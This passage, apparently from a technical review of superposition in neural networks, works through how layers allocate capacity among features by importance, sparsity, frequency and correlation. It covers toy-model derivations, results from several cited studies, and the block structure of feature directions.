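If a feature is active with probability p and zero otherwise, and its active values average to zero, its kurtosis is k = K/p, where K is the kurtosis of the active values. Making the feature half as common doubles k. For active values spread evenly between −a and a, K is 9/5, so k = 9/(5p). This gives a kurtosis of 1.8 if the feature is always active and 9 if it is active 20% of the time, and k exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

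The crossing point depends on the feature's values as well as on its sparsity. If an active feature is always either +a or −a, K is 1, and p must be below one third before k exceeds 3. If its values follow a normal distribution, K is already 3 and any sparsity is enough. A feature that is never exactly zero can also have high kurtosis. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6, so in this model features that follow it could share dimensions even if every feature were active on every input.

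### Five features in two dimensions

Consider a layer with two dimensions and five features, with importances 4, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Their values are uniform when active, and each feature is active 20% of the time, so k = 9. The formula becomes

Cᵢ = (4/3) · vᵢ/λ − 1/3

Finding λ takes some trial and error, because we don't know in advance which features will share. Suppose that the first feature is dedicated and the last is dropped. The other three then have one dimension between them. Their importances add up to 2.4, so

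(4/3) · 2.4/λ − 1 = 1

and λ = 1.6. The limits for sharing are 0.4 and 1.6, which confirms the guess, since 4 is above the range, 0.1 is below it and the other three importances lie inside. The capacities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.

The marginal benefits are consistent with this allocation. The threshold is 2λ² = 5.12. Feature 1 is above it even with a full dimension, at 32, and feature 5 is below it even with no capacity, at 0.32. Features 2, 3 and 4 are exactly at the threshold.

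We can write down the neurons too. One computes (2x₁)², which is 4x₁², exactly what the target requires. The other computes

(0.89x₂ + 0.73x₃ + 0.52x₄)²

and is polysemantic. Its coefficients for the three squares are 0.8, 0.53 and 0.27, where the target has 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and it adds three unwanted products. (Rotating the two neurons would make both of them polysemantic without changing the output or the capacities.) The average loss is about 5.0, of which 3.1 comes from the unwanted products. Giving features 1 and 2 a dimension each and dropping the rest would produce no unwanted products, but the loss would be about 8.1.

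The result changes with sparsity:

| Probability of being active | k | v = 4 | v = 1 | v = 0.8 | v = 0.6 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1% | 180 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the two most important features take all the dimensions. Sharing begins with the least important of the stored features and the most important of the dropped ones, as it did in the ReLU model with 20 features. Here it begins only when k exceeds 3.5, because when k is just above 3, the range for sharing is narrow and the importances 1 and 0.8 fall outside it. The fourth feature joins when p falls below 36% and the fifth when p falls below 4%.

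Feature 1 never shares a dimension, however rare the features become. As k grows, the formula for capacity approaches vᵢ/λ, so capacity becomes proportional to importance. Dividing two dimensions in proportion to importance would give feature 1 about 1.23 dimensions, which is more than the maximum of one.

### Relative importance

Multiplying all five importances by ten would multiply λ by ten and leave every capacity the same. To work out a feature's capacity, we therefore need to know the importance of the other features and the width of the layer as well as the feature's own importance. With three dimensions instead of two, and k still 9, the capacities would be 1, 0.92, 0.67, 0.42 and 0. Feature 2 would almost have its own dimension but still share a little of it, and feature 5 would still get nothing.

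A saturated layer has no leftover dimensions into which the network could pack unimportant features. Any capacity for feature 5 would have to come from features for which that capacity is more useful, so the best allocation gives feature 5 none. The features that share dimensions are those of intermediate importance. Greater sparsity lowers the importance a feature needs to be stored, but with a finite k there is always a level of importance below which features get no capacity.

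If k is above 3, N equally important features in m dimensions each get m/N of a dimension. Five such features in two dimensions would get 2/5 each, the same capacity as in the pentagon. If k is below 3, the best solution gives a whole dimension to each of m features, chosen arbitrarily, and drops the rest.

To see how one feature moves between these outcomes, Scherlis and colleagues considered N features of which all but one have importance 1. The remaining feature has importance V. As long as it isn't too different from the others, every feature shares. The feature becomes dedicated when

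V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1) / ((k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(N − 1))

and the layer drops it when

V ≤ 2(N − 1) / ((k − 3)m + 2(N − 1))

With six features in three dimensions and k = 9, the feature shares dimensions when V is between 0.36 and 1.82. As the features become sparser, the lower limit approaches 0 and the upper limit approaches (N − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. A feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others therefore always has its own dimension. At k = 3 both limits are 1, so the feature goes directly from being dropped to having its own dimension when it becomes more important than the others.

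Plotting capacity against V and sparsity gives a phase diagram. At high density, the diagram has an abrupt boundary, which ends at a point and opens into a wedge where the feature shares dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a physical system in which a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point, beyond which the change is gradual. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the marginal benefit has kinks at the edges of the wedge.

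### The same diagram with a ReLU

Scherlis and colleagues then trained both their model and the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on six features, varying the importance of one. They used the square, the ReLU and the GELU (a smoothed ReLU) as activation functions. In their own model, they changed the target to match the activation function. The diagrams for their model all had the same general shape, with an abrupt jump at low sparsity and a gradual change at high sparsity. So the exact solution is a reasonable guide to a somewhat wider family of models that compute this kind of sum.

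The model of Elhage and colleagues had a wider region of sharing. In much of that region, the feature's capacity stayed close to one half instead of changing steadily with importance. One half is the capacity of a feature in an opposite pair. Once the feature is in a pair, a moderate change in its importance has little effect on its capacity.

The more serious difference is that in the model of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen in the quadratic model, or in the model of Elhage and colleagues with six features in five dimensions. High importance therefore doesn't always secure a dedicated dimension.

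The losses described in the previous section suggest an explanation. Six features fit into three dimensions as three opposite pairs, which add a loss proportional to p². If the most important feature had its own dimension, the other five would have to fit into two. The layer would then either drop one of them or use directions with positive overlap, such as a pentagon. Either choice causes some error even when only one feature is active, so the loss is proportional to p. However much more important one feature is, the three pairs have a lower loss when the features are rare enough, because p² is then much smaller than p. With six features in five dimensions, only one pair is necessary, and it can consist of two unimportant features.

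In the quadratic model, squaring does not remove negative interference as a ReLU does, and the loss from the unwanted products stays constant as features become rarer. This is probably why the model's most important feature keeps a whole dimension at any sparsity.

The kurtosis threshold doesn't carry over to the ReLU model either. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the kurtosis rises above 3 when p falls below about 21%. In the earlier example with two such features of equal importance, representing them in opposite directions was better than dropping one whenever p was below 33%. Shi and colleagues advise against applying the threshold to another model without checking that model's loss and the distribution of its features.

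Even identical features can get unequal amounts of capacity. In the narrow ReLU models of Guo and colleagues, the lengths of the directions fell into two groups, one near zero for the dropped features and one well above it, with little variation within each group. Their approximate formula for the loss suggests why. The error on a stored feature is inversely proportional to the fraction of a dimension it gets. If that fraction is very small, storing the feature would produce more error than dropping it, so a very small amount of capacity is useless. Beyond a certain point, extra capacity helps a great deal, and after that it helps less and less. The best way to divide a small budget among identical features is therefore to give some of them a useful amount and the others nothing. The marginal-benefit rule still holds for the features that share dimensions, but it no longer determines a single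 allocation.

### Isolated neurons in large networks

The importance of each feature in a large trained network is unknown, so the rule can only be tested indirectly. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a related model of allocation to predict how many neurons should have a clear meaning as networks grow.

Their model gives each feature an isolation score s, which compares the feature's signal with the interference from other features in the neuron that represents it best. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance multiplied by log(1 + s), and the total of all the scores cannot exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons. The marginal benefit is the importance divided by 1 + s, so equalising it gives

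s = importance/threshold − 1

for every feature whose importance is above the threshold, and s = 0 for the rest. The logarithm guarantees diminishing returns, so this model has no counterpart to the kurtosis condition. It also has no upper limit like a capacity of 1: an important feature keeps becoming cleaner as the network grows. And a score of zero means that the network stores the feature mixed with others, whereas a capacity of zero means that it doesn't store the feature.

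Dravid and colleagues assumed that the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to 1/r^β, for some β above 1. The number of features above any fixed level of isolation then grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β. Larger networks should therefore have a greater number of cleanly isolated features, but these should make up a smaller fraction of all neurons. Features that were already isolated in a smaller network should become cleaner in a larger one, but the average neuron outside that group should not.

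One study looked for features that have a neuron to themselves among "Rosetta neurons", whose activations match those of a neuron in another, independently trained network when both networks get the same inputs. Neurons that mix many features should rarely match, because each network is likely to mix them differently. In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion, the number of matching neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons therefore had three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had very few matches, with no consistent trend.

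This growth is weak evidence for the allocation model, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure the importance of any feature, and the model can fit any power below 1 with some choice of β. The second prediction is a better test. In the Pythia language models, the output of a typical Rosetta neuron concentrated on fewer words as the models grew, while other neurons remained unselective. In vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they had a single visual feature in common. The share of neurons that got a yes rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. Neurons with a clear meaning may be easier to match, which would explain a difference between the groups but not why it widens with scale.

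In larger Pythia models, the texts that most strongly activated the matching neurons also included more code and mathematics, relative to how common such texts were in the data, and less general prose and conversation. All these models were trained on the same mixture of text, so greater exposure to code cannot explain the change. The change is consistent with the idea that extra neurons let a network isolate less important features, if features specific to code and mathematics are less important because they are useful on fewer inputs.

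## What takes the place of importance in realistic data: frequency and correlation

A language model's training loss has no importance weights. It measures only how well the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so a feature matters to training only if it improves those predictions. Its importance is roughly

(how often the feature is active) × (how much the loss rises on those inputs if the network lacks it)

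A rare feature can therefore matter more than a common one. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, an online report of a small experiment, gives the example of an image classifier, where detecting dogs may be far more useful on average than detecting how dark the background is. That could be true even if dark backgrounds were more common than dogs.

If every weight vᵢ in the toy model is set to 1, a feature's importance depends only on how often it is active (pᵢ) and how large its values are. If the layer drops feature i and outputs zero for it, the average error is pᵢ times the average of xᵢ² on the inputs where the feature is active. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, this is pᵢ.

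### A frequent feature is a costly partner

The earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension gave both the same probability of being active. Suppose now that these probabilities are p₁ and p₂. If the features are independent, both are active with probability p₁p₂, and an opposite pair then loses both values. Sharing therefore costs (v₁ + v₂)p₁p₂, while dropping feature 2 costs v₂p₂. Since p₂ appears in both costs, it cancels, and sharing is better when

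p₁ < v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

Of the two features' frequencies, only the partner's affects whether feature 2 should share a dimension or be dropped. If feature 2 becomes rarer, the loss from dropping it and the loss from sharing shrink by the same factor. With equal weights, feature 2 should share with feature 1 if feature 1 is active on less than half of the inputs. (If a bias fills in the dropped feature's average value, this threshold is multiplied by 1 − p₂, which changes it little when feature 2 is rare.) A partner that is active 60% of the time would spoil 60% of feature 2's appearances, and each time the layer would lose both features' values instead of only feature 2's.

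Importance that comes from frequency therefore affects sharing differently from importance that comes from a large weight. For example, suppose the total importance, pᵢvᵢ, of two features differs by a factor of 9. If both are active on 20% of inputs and their weights are 9 and 1, sharing adds 0.4 to the expected loss and dropping the less important feature adds 0.2, so the layer should drop it. If both have a weight of 1 and they are active on 18% and 2% of inputs, sharing adds about 0.007 and dropping the rarer feature adds 0.02, so they should share.

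Frequency also affects which features should form pairs. Suppose four equally weighted features are active on 40%, 30%, 2% and 1% of inputs. With three dimensions, the layer needs only one opposite pair, and the loss is lowest if the two rarest features form it. With two dimensions, the layer can store all four features only by forming two pairs. The loss is then lowest if the most common feature is paired with the rarest, and at 0.02 it is still below the 0.03 from dropping the two rare features. Even the most common feature then shares a dimension, because the feature it is paired with is rarely active.

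### Thousands of features with unequal frequencies

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, in which the r-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/r. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the ReLU toy model on up to 10,240 independent features, making the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^α. A larger α makes frequency fall more steeply with rank. They used no importance weights, and in most of their experiments an average of one feature was active per input.

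Liu and colleagues controlled how much the features shared dimensions through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With enough weight decay, each feature's direction had a length near 1 or near 0. The directions with a length near 1 belonged to the most frequent features, and there were roughly as many of them as there were dimensions. They call this weak superposition. Almost all of the loss came from the dropped features, and that part is proportional to the sum of their frequencies. For α above 1, this sum shrinks roughly as 1/m^(α−1) as the layer's width m grows. At α = 1.2, doubling the width should therefore remove only about 13% of the loss.

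Replacing weight decay with a term that pulled the length of every direction toward 1 produced strong superposition. The layer then stored all the features, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the layer's width, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held whether feature frequency fell with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly, except that the loss fell faster for steep power laws, with α above about 1.5.

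The models still represented frequent and rare features differently. The directions of the most frequent features were longer than 1, and those of the rarer ones were slightly shorter than 1. In a layer with m dimensions, about m²/2 features were in the longer group, or around 50 of 1,000 features when m was ten. Within this group, the squared cosine between two directions averaged about 1/m, close to the minimum possible for so many directions. The rarer features overlapped more, and in some models their average squared cosine was near 1, so they lay almost along a single line. Liu and colleagues suggest that training squeezes rare features into a small region, where they interfere with each other but only a little with frequent features. They add that two distinct groups are probably an oversimplification, and that a feature's share of the space may shrink continuously as its frequency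 falls.

These experiments do not show that training would store every feature if left to itself, because the added term keeps rare features from shrinking to zero. Guo and colleagues used neither that term nor weight decay, and their narrower layers dropped some features even when all were equal. The layer stores everything only above a critical width of order

E log(N/E)

where E is the average number of features active at once. This is the earlier estimate of about 265 dimensions for N = 10,000 and E = 50. Trained layers with 350 or more dimensions did store every feature. According to the formula, doubling the number of features would require only about 35 more dimensions, but doubling the number active at once would require almost twice the width. The critical width is about twice the width at which storing a feature and dropping it lead to the same error on that feature, because each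 added feature also increases the errors on all the others.

Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal, with α = 0.2 and ten features active on average. As they widened the layer, it tended to store the most frequent features first. The total loss fell, but the critical width rose because storing the rarest features reduced the loss less. Among the stored features, more frequent ones had smaller overlaps with the rest and occupied more of the space, but their direction vectors were shorter.

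They measured the space each feature takes up with its leverage score, a share of the dimensions that, like capacity, lies between 0 and 1. A feature's leverage score is at least as large as its capacity, and the scores of all stored features add up to m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average score is 0.1, and the squared cosines between a feature with that score and all the others add up to about 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. For a feature with a score of 0.2, they add up to only about 4.

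The model filters out interference with a negative bias and makes features longer to compensate for that bias, as in the pentagon. A frequent feature receives less interference, so it needs less negative bias and less extra length, which is why it is shorter.

The two papers therefore agree about overlaps and disagree about lengths:

| Training | Frequent features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, weight decay | length near 1, little overlap | length near 0 |
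| Liu and colleagues, lengths pulled toward 1 | length above 1, smaller overlaps | length slightly below 1, larger overlaps |
| Guo and colleagues, below the critical width | mostly stored | more often dropped, with length near 0 |
| Guo and colleagues, above the critical width | shorter, smaller overlaps | longer, larger overlaps |

The term that pulls lengths toward 1 may explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues also studied much steeper frequency distributions and usually had fewer active features. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, the length of a direction is an unreliable measure of a feature's importance, except that a length near zero indicates a dropped feature. But when Guo and colleagues raised α to 2, lengths in narrow layers fell continuously with rank, leaving no gap between stored and dropped features. The gap was clear for α up to about 1, which is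 close to the value for word frequencies.

### Features that matter in different contexts

A feature's effect on the loss can also depend on the rest of the input. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* describes a hypothetical language model that reads comedies and tragedies. Repetition may be equally common in both but matter more in comedies, where it is often part of a joke, while exclamation marks may matter more in tragedies. One might expect these features to share a dimension easily, since the two never matter at the same time.

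The experiment tested this with 20 independent features in ten dimensions. For each input, the loss counted only the ten "comedy" features or the ten "tragedy" features. The trained layers stored roughly 16 to 18 features, about as many as layers trained with fixed importances. Features from the same half interfered as readily as features from different halves. When the irrelevant half was instead set to zero for each input, the layer stored all 20 features, and no two from the same half interfered.

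This is because an active feature disturbs its partner whether or not the loss counts it at that moment. The context was also independent of the features' values in this setup, so averaging the loss over contexts gives exactly the loss with each feature's importance fixed at its average. The best weights are therefore the same. The post suggests, but did not test, that a network able to recognise the context might store narrower features, such as "repetition in a comedy", which are zero in all other texts, so they can share dimensions more easily.

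### When correlated features help each other

What matters for an opposite pair is how often its members are active together. If this happens with probability q, sharing costs (v₁ + v₂)q, and it beats dropping feature 2 when

q/p₂ < v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

The left side is the probability that feature 1 is active when feature 2 is. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without increasing the model's loss. Features that often occur together are poorly suited to pointing in opposite directions, but they can share a dimension by pointing in the same direction.

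In McGrath's "confused" solution, an arrangement of this kind, both readouts return the average of the two features. The averaging does less harm if the features are correlated, because both readouts are exactly right whenever two on/off features are both active or both absent.

Let two equally weighted features each be active with probability p, and let c be the probability that one is active when the other is. The opposite pair costs 2pc, the shared direction costs p(1 − c), and dropping one feature, with a bias to fill in its average, costs p(1 − p). For p = 0.1, the costs are:

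| Chance that the partner is also active (c) | Opposite directions | Same direction | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10% (independent) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Representing two features in the same direction works better than representing them in opposite directions when c exceeds one third. If the features always occur together, a linear readout recovers both perfectly, yet each has a capacity of only one half. Two independent features in opposite directions also have a capacity of one half each, but no linear readout can fully recover them.

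Prieto and colleagues studied this effect in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each input listed which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the ReLU toy model to reconstruct these lists without importance weights. The inputs have realistic frequencies and correlations, and the features are known because each one is the presence of a word.

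The word "Christmas" shows how the trained model uses correlation. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the model returned about 0.2 instead of 1. When words such as "December" and "Day" appeared with it, they supplied much of the rest. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas", interference from other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and ReLU suppress the false signal. This reliance on related words weakens the model's signal for "Christmas" in an unusual context.

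The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. The model returned almost nothing for the word when it appeared alone, but in ordinary text the reconstruction explained more than half of its variance. The same was true of the band members' surnames. These words are too rare to have nearly independent dimensions, but the words that tend to appear with them can help the model reconstruct them.

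Weight decay encourages this kind of sharing. In the example with two features, the squared weights sum to 1 when the features point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions, so a penalty on weights favours the shared direction. Prieto and colleagues found more of this reinforcing interference in models with weight decay and in narrow layers. With the independent features that Liu and colleagues used, weight decay mainly caused the layer to store fewer features. The effect of weight decay therefore depends on whether the features occur together.

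### Does an important feature stand alone?

Prieto and colleagues tested which words a linear decoder could read in a model with 800 dimensions. They counted a word as readable if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words passed. Another 4,073 words were readable only with a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 were readable with neither decoder, presumably because the model reconstructed them too poorly.

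This result seems to fit the simple account in which frequent features get their own dimensions, rarer ones share and the rarest are dropped, but it doesn't establish it. There are fewer linearly readable words than dimensions, so each could have its own, but a linear readout can also succeed without a dedicated dimension, as the pair that always occurs together shows. In the text data, a linear decoder explained about 98% of the variance of the month names, although no two months had perpendicular directions. The threshold is also low, since even a feature in an independent opposite pair would just reach it. The 522 words may therefore include some with nearly separate directions and others that rely heavily on related words.

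Frequency alone may not determine when a feature stops sharing dimensions, either. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another before those for the Roman numerals I to X did. The two groups differ in both frequency and correlation, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The model kept partial information about many of the words it reconstructed poorly. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained tended to lie near words with related meanings, along directions the model used for words that often appear with them. Such a direction indicates that the text is about medicine, for instance, but doesn't reliably indicate which medical word appeared. A researcher who found a rare word in a sensible position could therefore wrongly conclude that the layer stores that word accurately.

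### Evidence from trained language models

Researchers have rarely measured directly how overlap depends on a feature's frequency or importance in trained language models. The existing work mostly concerns tokens, each of which has a known frequency and a known vector in the model's first or last weight matrix.

Liu and colleagues examined the output head, the final matrix, which scores every possible next token. They treated each token as a feature and its row of the matrix as the feature's direction. The models came from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families and had about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All had far more tokens than dimensions, and none had a row of length zero, so they concluded that the models were in strong superposition. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, although the data were noisy.

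They then fitted the prediction loss on four text collections with a term proportional to 1/m^a plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The fit gave an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 they expected under strong superposition. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models, another language-model family.

This agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how these models allocate space. Directions chosen at random also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, so the overlaps don't show that training arranged the tokens by importance. Liu and colleagues averaged over all pairs of tokens and did not check whether frequent tokens overlapped less. Wider models usually have more layers, and the extra layers also lower the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that measuring the output head does not identify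 what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network.

The output head may also be a special case. A token with a zero vector would always get a score of zero, but the model usually needs to give a rare token a very low score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore favour a nonzero vector that points away from the others. Every token, however unimportant, would then be represented in the matrix, which would provide little evidence about whether earlier layers drop features.

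Work on token embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent its input tokens, is only partly consistent with the toy models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, which matches the model of Guo and colleagues. In language models that encode text rather than generate it, *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that tokens of similar frequency cluster together and that the vectors of rare tokens carry little meaning. This resembles the crowding of rare features that Liu and colleagues described. But crowding need not be an efficient use of limited space. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) linked the growing similarity of token vectors to the way training updates rare tokens, and treated it as a defect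 to correct.

Two other results connect frequency to what a model represents, but neither measures overlap between features. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often the two names occurred together in the training data, the more likely the model was to represent the relation linearly. This fits the finding that the most frequent words in the text model were linearly readable. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that last-layer dimensions with extreme activations on most inputs help the model predict frequent words. These few dimensions are therefore useful in almost every context, though the other dimensions can counteract them when a frequent word would be wrong.

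Some indirect evidence also supports a critical width. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. The narrow models' loss levelled off below a width that scaled as E log(N/E), which Sarkar and Deka attributed to dropped features. A more direct test would need a list of a language model's features, with each feature's frequency, direction and effect on the loss. Guo and colleagues propose using sparse autoencoders to test some of their predictions this way, but have not yet done so.

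## How features that share are arranged

A feature's capacity determines how much of the space it gets, but not its direction. Scherlis and colleagues proved that in a saturated layer, where the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the stored features always split into blocks. A dedicated feature has a block to itself. Features in different blocks have perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere. Each block has its own subspace, and the capacities of its features add up to the number of dimensions in that subspace.

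Within a block, the directions cover the subspace evenly. For every vector u of length 1 in the subspace,

Σ (u · wᵢ)² = λ

where the sum runs over the features in the block and λ is a constant for that block. If we point u along one of the features, the left side becomes the denominator of that feature's capacity divided by ‖wᵢ‖². It follows that

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / λ

so capacity is proportional to squared length within a block. Different blocks can have different values of λ, so comparing lengths across blocks reveals little about capacity.

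Ivanov and colleagues give a short proof that saturation requires this structure. Each feature's capacity is at most its leverage score from the previous section. The leverage scores add up to m if the directions span the whole layer, so the capacities can add up to m only if each one equals the feature's leverage score. That happens only when multiplying wᵢ by the matrix WWᵀ scales it by a factor λ without changing its direction. Vectors that a symmetric matrix scales by different factors are perpendicular, so features with different values of λ must belong to different blocks.

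### Lengths and angles in the worked example

In the earlier example with five features in two dimensions, three features shared one axis, with squared lengths of 0.8, 0.53 and 0.27. In a one-dimensional block, λ is the sum of the squared lengths, here 1.6. Dividing each squared length by λ gives the capacities found before, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Features that share a single axis all lie on the same line, but in a plane the angles between them can vary. If the layer has three dimensions, the same three features share a plane, with capacities of 0.92, 0.67 and 0.42 and squared lengths of 0.98, 0.71 and 0.44. The evenness condition then fixes the angles between them. The two less important features lie on lines only 33 degrees apart, while the line of the most important one is 78 degrees from one of them and 69 degrees from the other. Less important features have shorter vectors, and they lie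 closer together because long vectors count for more in the sum, so it takes two short vectors on nearly the same line to balance a long one.

### Small shapes in the ReLU model

Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU model on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. One might expect the number of dimensions per stored feature to fall smoothly as the features become rarer. Instead it stayed close to 1 and then close to 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. At 1/2, the features had formed opposite pairs. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

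| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dot products (length 1) | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. Five electrons form a triangle around the equator with one more at each pole. The polar axis is perpendicular to the plane of the triangle, so five features arranged this way split into two groups. The three in the triangle share two dimensions, which gives each a capacity of 2/3, and the two at the poles share the remaining dimension, which gives each a capacity of 1/2. The trained models had these capacities, not the 3/5 that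 each feature would have if all five shared the space equally.

The blocks are small partly because the ReLU removes negative interference but not positive interference. A space with m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions with no positive overlap, and it reaches that limit only when the directions form m opposite pairs, each perpendicular to the rest. This is probably why the pairs persisted over such a wide range of sparsity. Storing more than two features per dimension requires some positive overlap, as in the pentagon. Small blocks also limit how many features can interfere with any one feature.

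Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Unequal features

Features that differ in importance or frequency distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon in which each feature was active on 5% of inputs, then changed how often one of them was active. When that feature was more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature dropped, and the capacity of each of the other four rose to 1/2.

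The loss curves for the pentagon and the two pairs cross at this point. Storing the fifth feature forces positive overlaps among the other four, and the error from those overlaps remains however rare the fifth feature becomes, but the error from dropping it shrinks in proportion to its frequency.

Correlation influences which features overlap. In one experiment, 20 features formed two groups of ten, and the features in a group always occurred together. In a model with ten dimensions, each group had a set of nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between groups. Inputs that contained only one group caused hardly any interference, although the model stored twice as many features as it had dimensions. If real networks arrange features this way, methods that assume perpendicular directions might work on text about a single subject, even if they fail on text in general.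 Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions.

### One large block in the quadratic model

In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large block. Because of how the loss depends on length, every feature that shares has the same ratio of squared length to capacity at the best allocation, as a single block requires. A single block also allows any capacities between 0 and 1, as long as they add up to a whole number of dimensions. With small blocks, the capacities in each block would have to add up to a whole number, which rarely happens for a handful of features with unequal importance. Opposite pairs have no special advantage in this model, because its loss contains only the squares of the dot products.

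In the ReLU model, a feature that is active alone with value xᵢ has a readout of ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ before the bias, so its direction should have a length near 1, whatever its capacity. Features of equal length in the same block must have equal capacity, so with only one block the model would have little freedom to give some features more space than others. Separate blocks remove that restriction. With directions of length 1, λ is 1 for a dedicated feature, 3/2 for a triangle and 2 for an opposite pair, and all three can exist in the same layer.

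The size of the blocks affects how easily we can interpret individual neurons. Suppose a layer with 30 dimensions stores 60 features as opposite pairs. We can choose axes so that each neuron responds to only two features, one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative. If the same 60 features form one large block that can't be divided, no choice of axes separates them into small groups, and neurons will generally mix many features. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that choosing an architecture that produces small blocks could limit polysemanticity.

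Training may not align features with the convenient axes, however, and the basic ReLU toy model has no preferred axes at all. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a model with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 copies at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. At low sparsity, each neuron responded to one feature. As sparsity rose, neurons responded to more features, and some models contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the extra ReLU doesn't help with the task and the trained model bypasses it where possible.

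### Finding the blocks from WWᵀ

The dot products between feature directions in WᵀW show a block pattern only if the features are listed in the right order. Ivanov and colleagues instead use WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per dimension and doesn't depend on the order of the features. They look for its eigenspaces, the sets of vectors that the matrix stretches by the same factor, called the eigenvalue.

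In one example, five features share three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a horizontal plane, while heads and tails form an opposite pair on the vertical axis. WWᵀ multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vertical vector by 2. Rotating all the features together would turn these two eigenspaces but leave their eigenvalues unchanged. Each feature lies in one eigenspace, so its capacity is its squared length divided by that eigenspace's eigenvalue. This gives 2/3 for each of rock, paper and scissors, and 1/2 for each of heads and tails.

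Blocks with the same eigenvalue are grouped together. For example, two perpendicular pairs of opposite unit vectors span a plane in which WWᵀ doubles every vector, so the four features look like one group. Telling such cases apart requires the dot products between features in the group. Ivanov and colleagues analyse these dot products by comparing the eigenspaces of the group's own WᵀW with those of known symmetrical arrangements.

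In trained toy models with 1,024 features, which were close to saturation, capacity within a group generally rose linearly with squared length, as predicted, at a slope close to one divided by the eigenvalue. The fit was looser for very sparse features, some of which were spread over several eigenspaces. A layer near saturation can't have many features spread out like this that also have large shares of the space. For example, if the capacities add up to 99% of the dimensions, the features whose capacity is at least 10% below their leverage score can account for at most 10% of the total leverage.

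Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the method recovers the full arrangement only in saturated layers, and that they verified saturation only in toy models. They also attribute part of the clean result to the toy model's task of reconstructing its own input, which makes the training gradient depend on the weights only through WᵀW. Nobody has directly measured whether features in other networks stay within single eigenspaces. In a language model, the feature directions are also unknown, so researchers would have to estimate W first, and errors in that estimate could change the eigenspaces.

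### Features with more than one dimension

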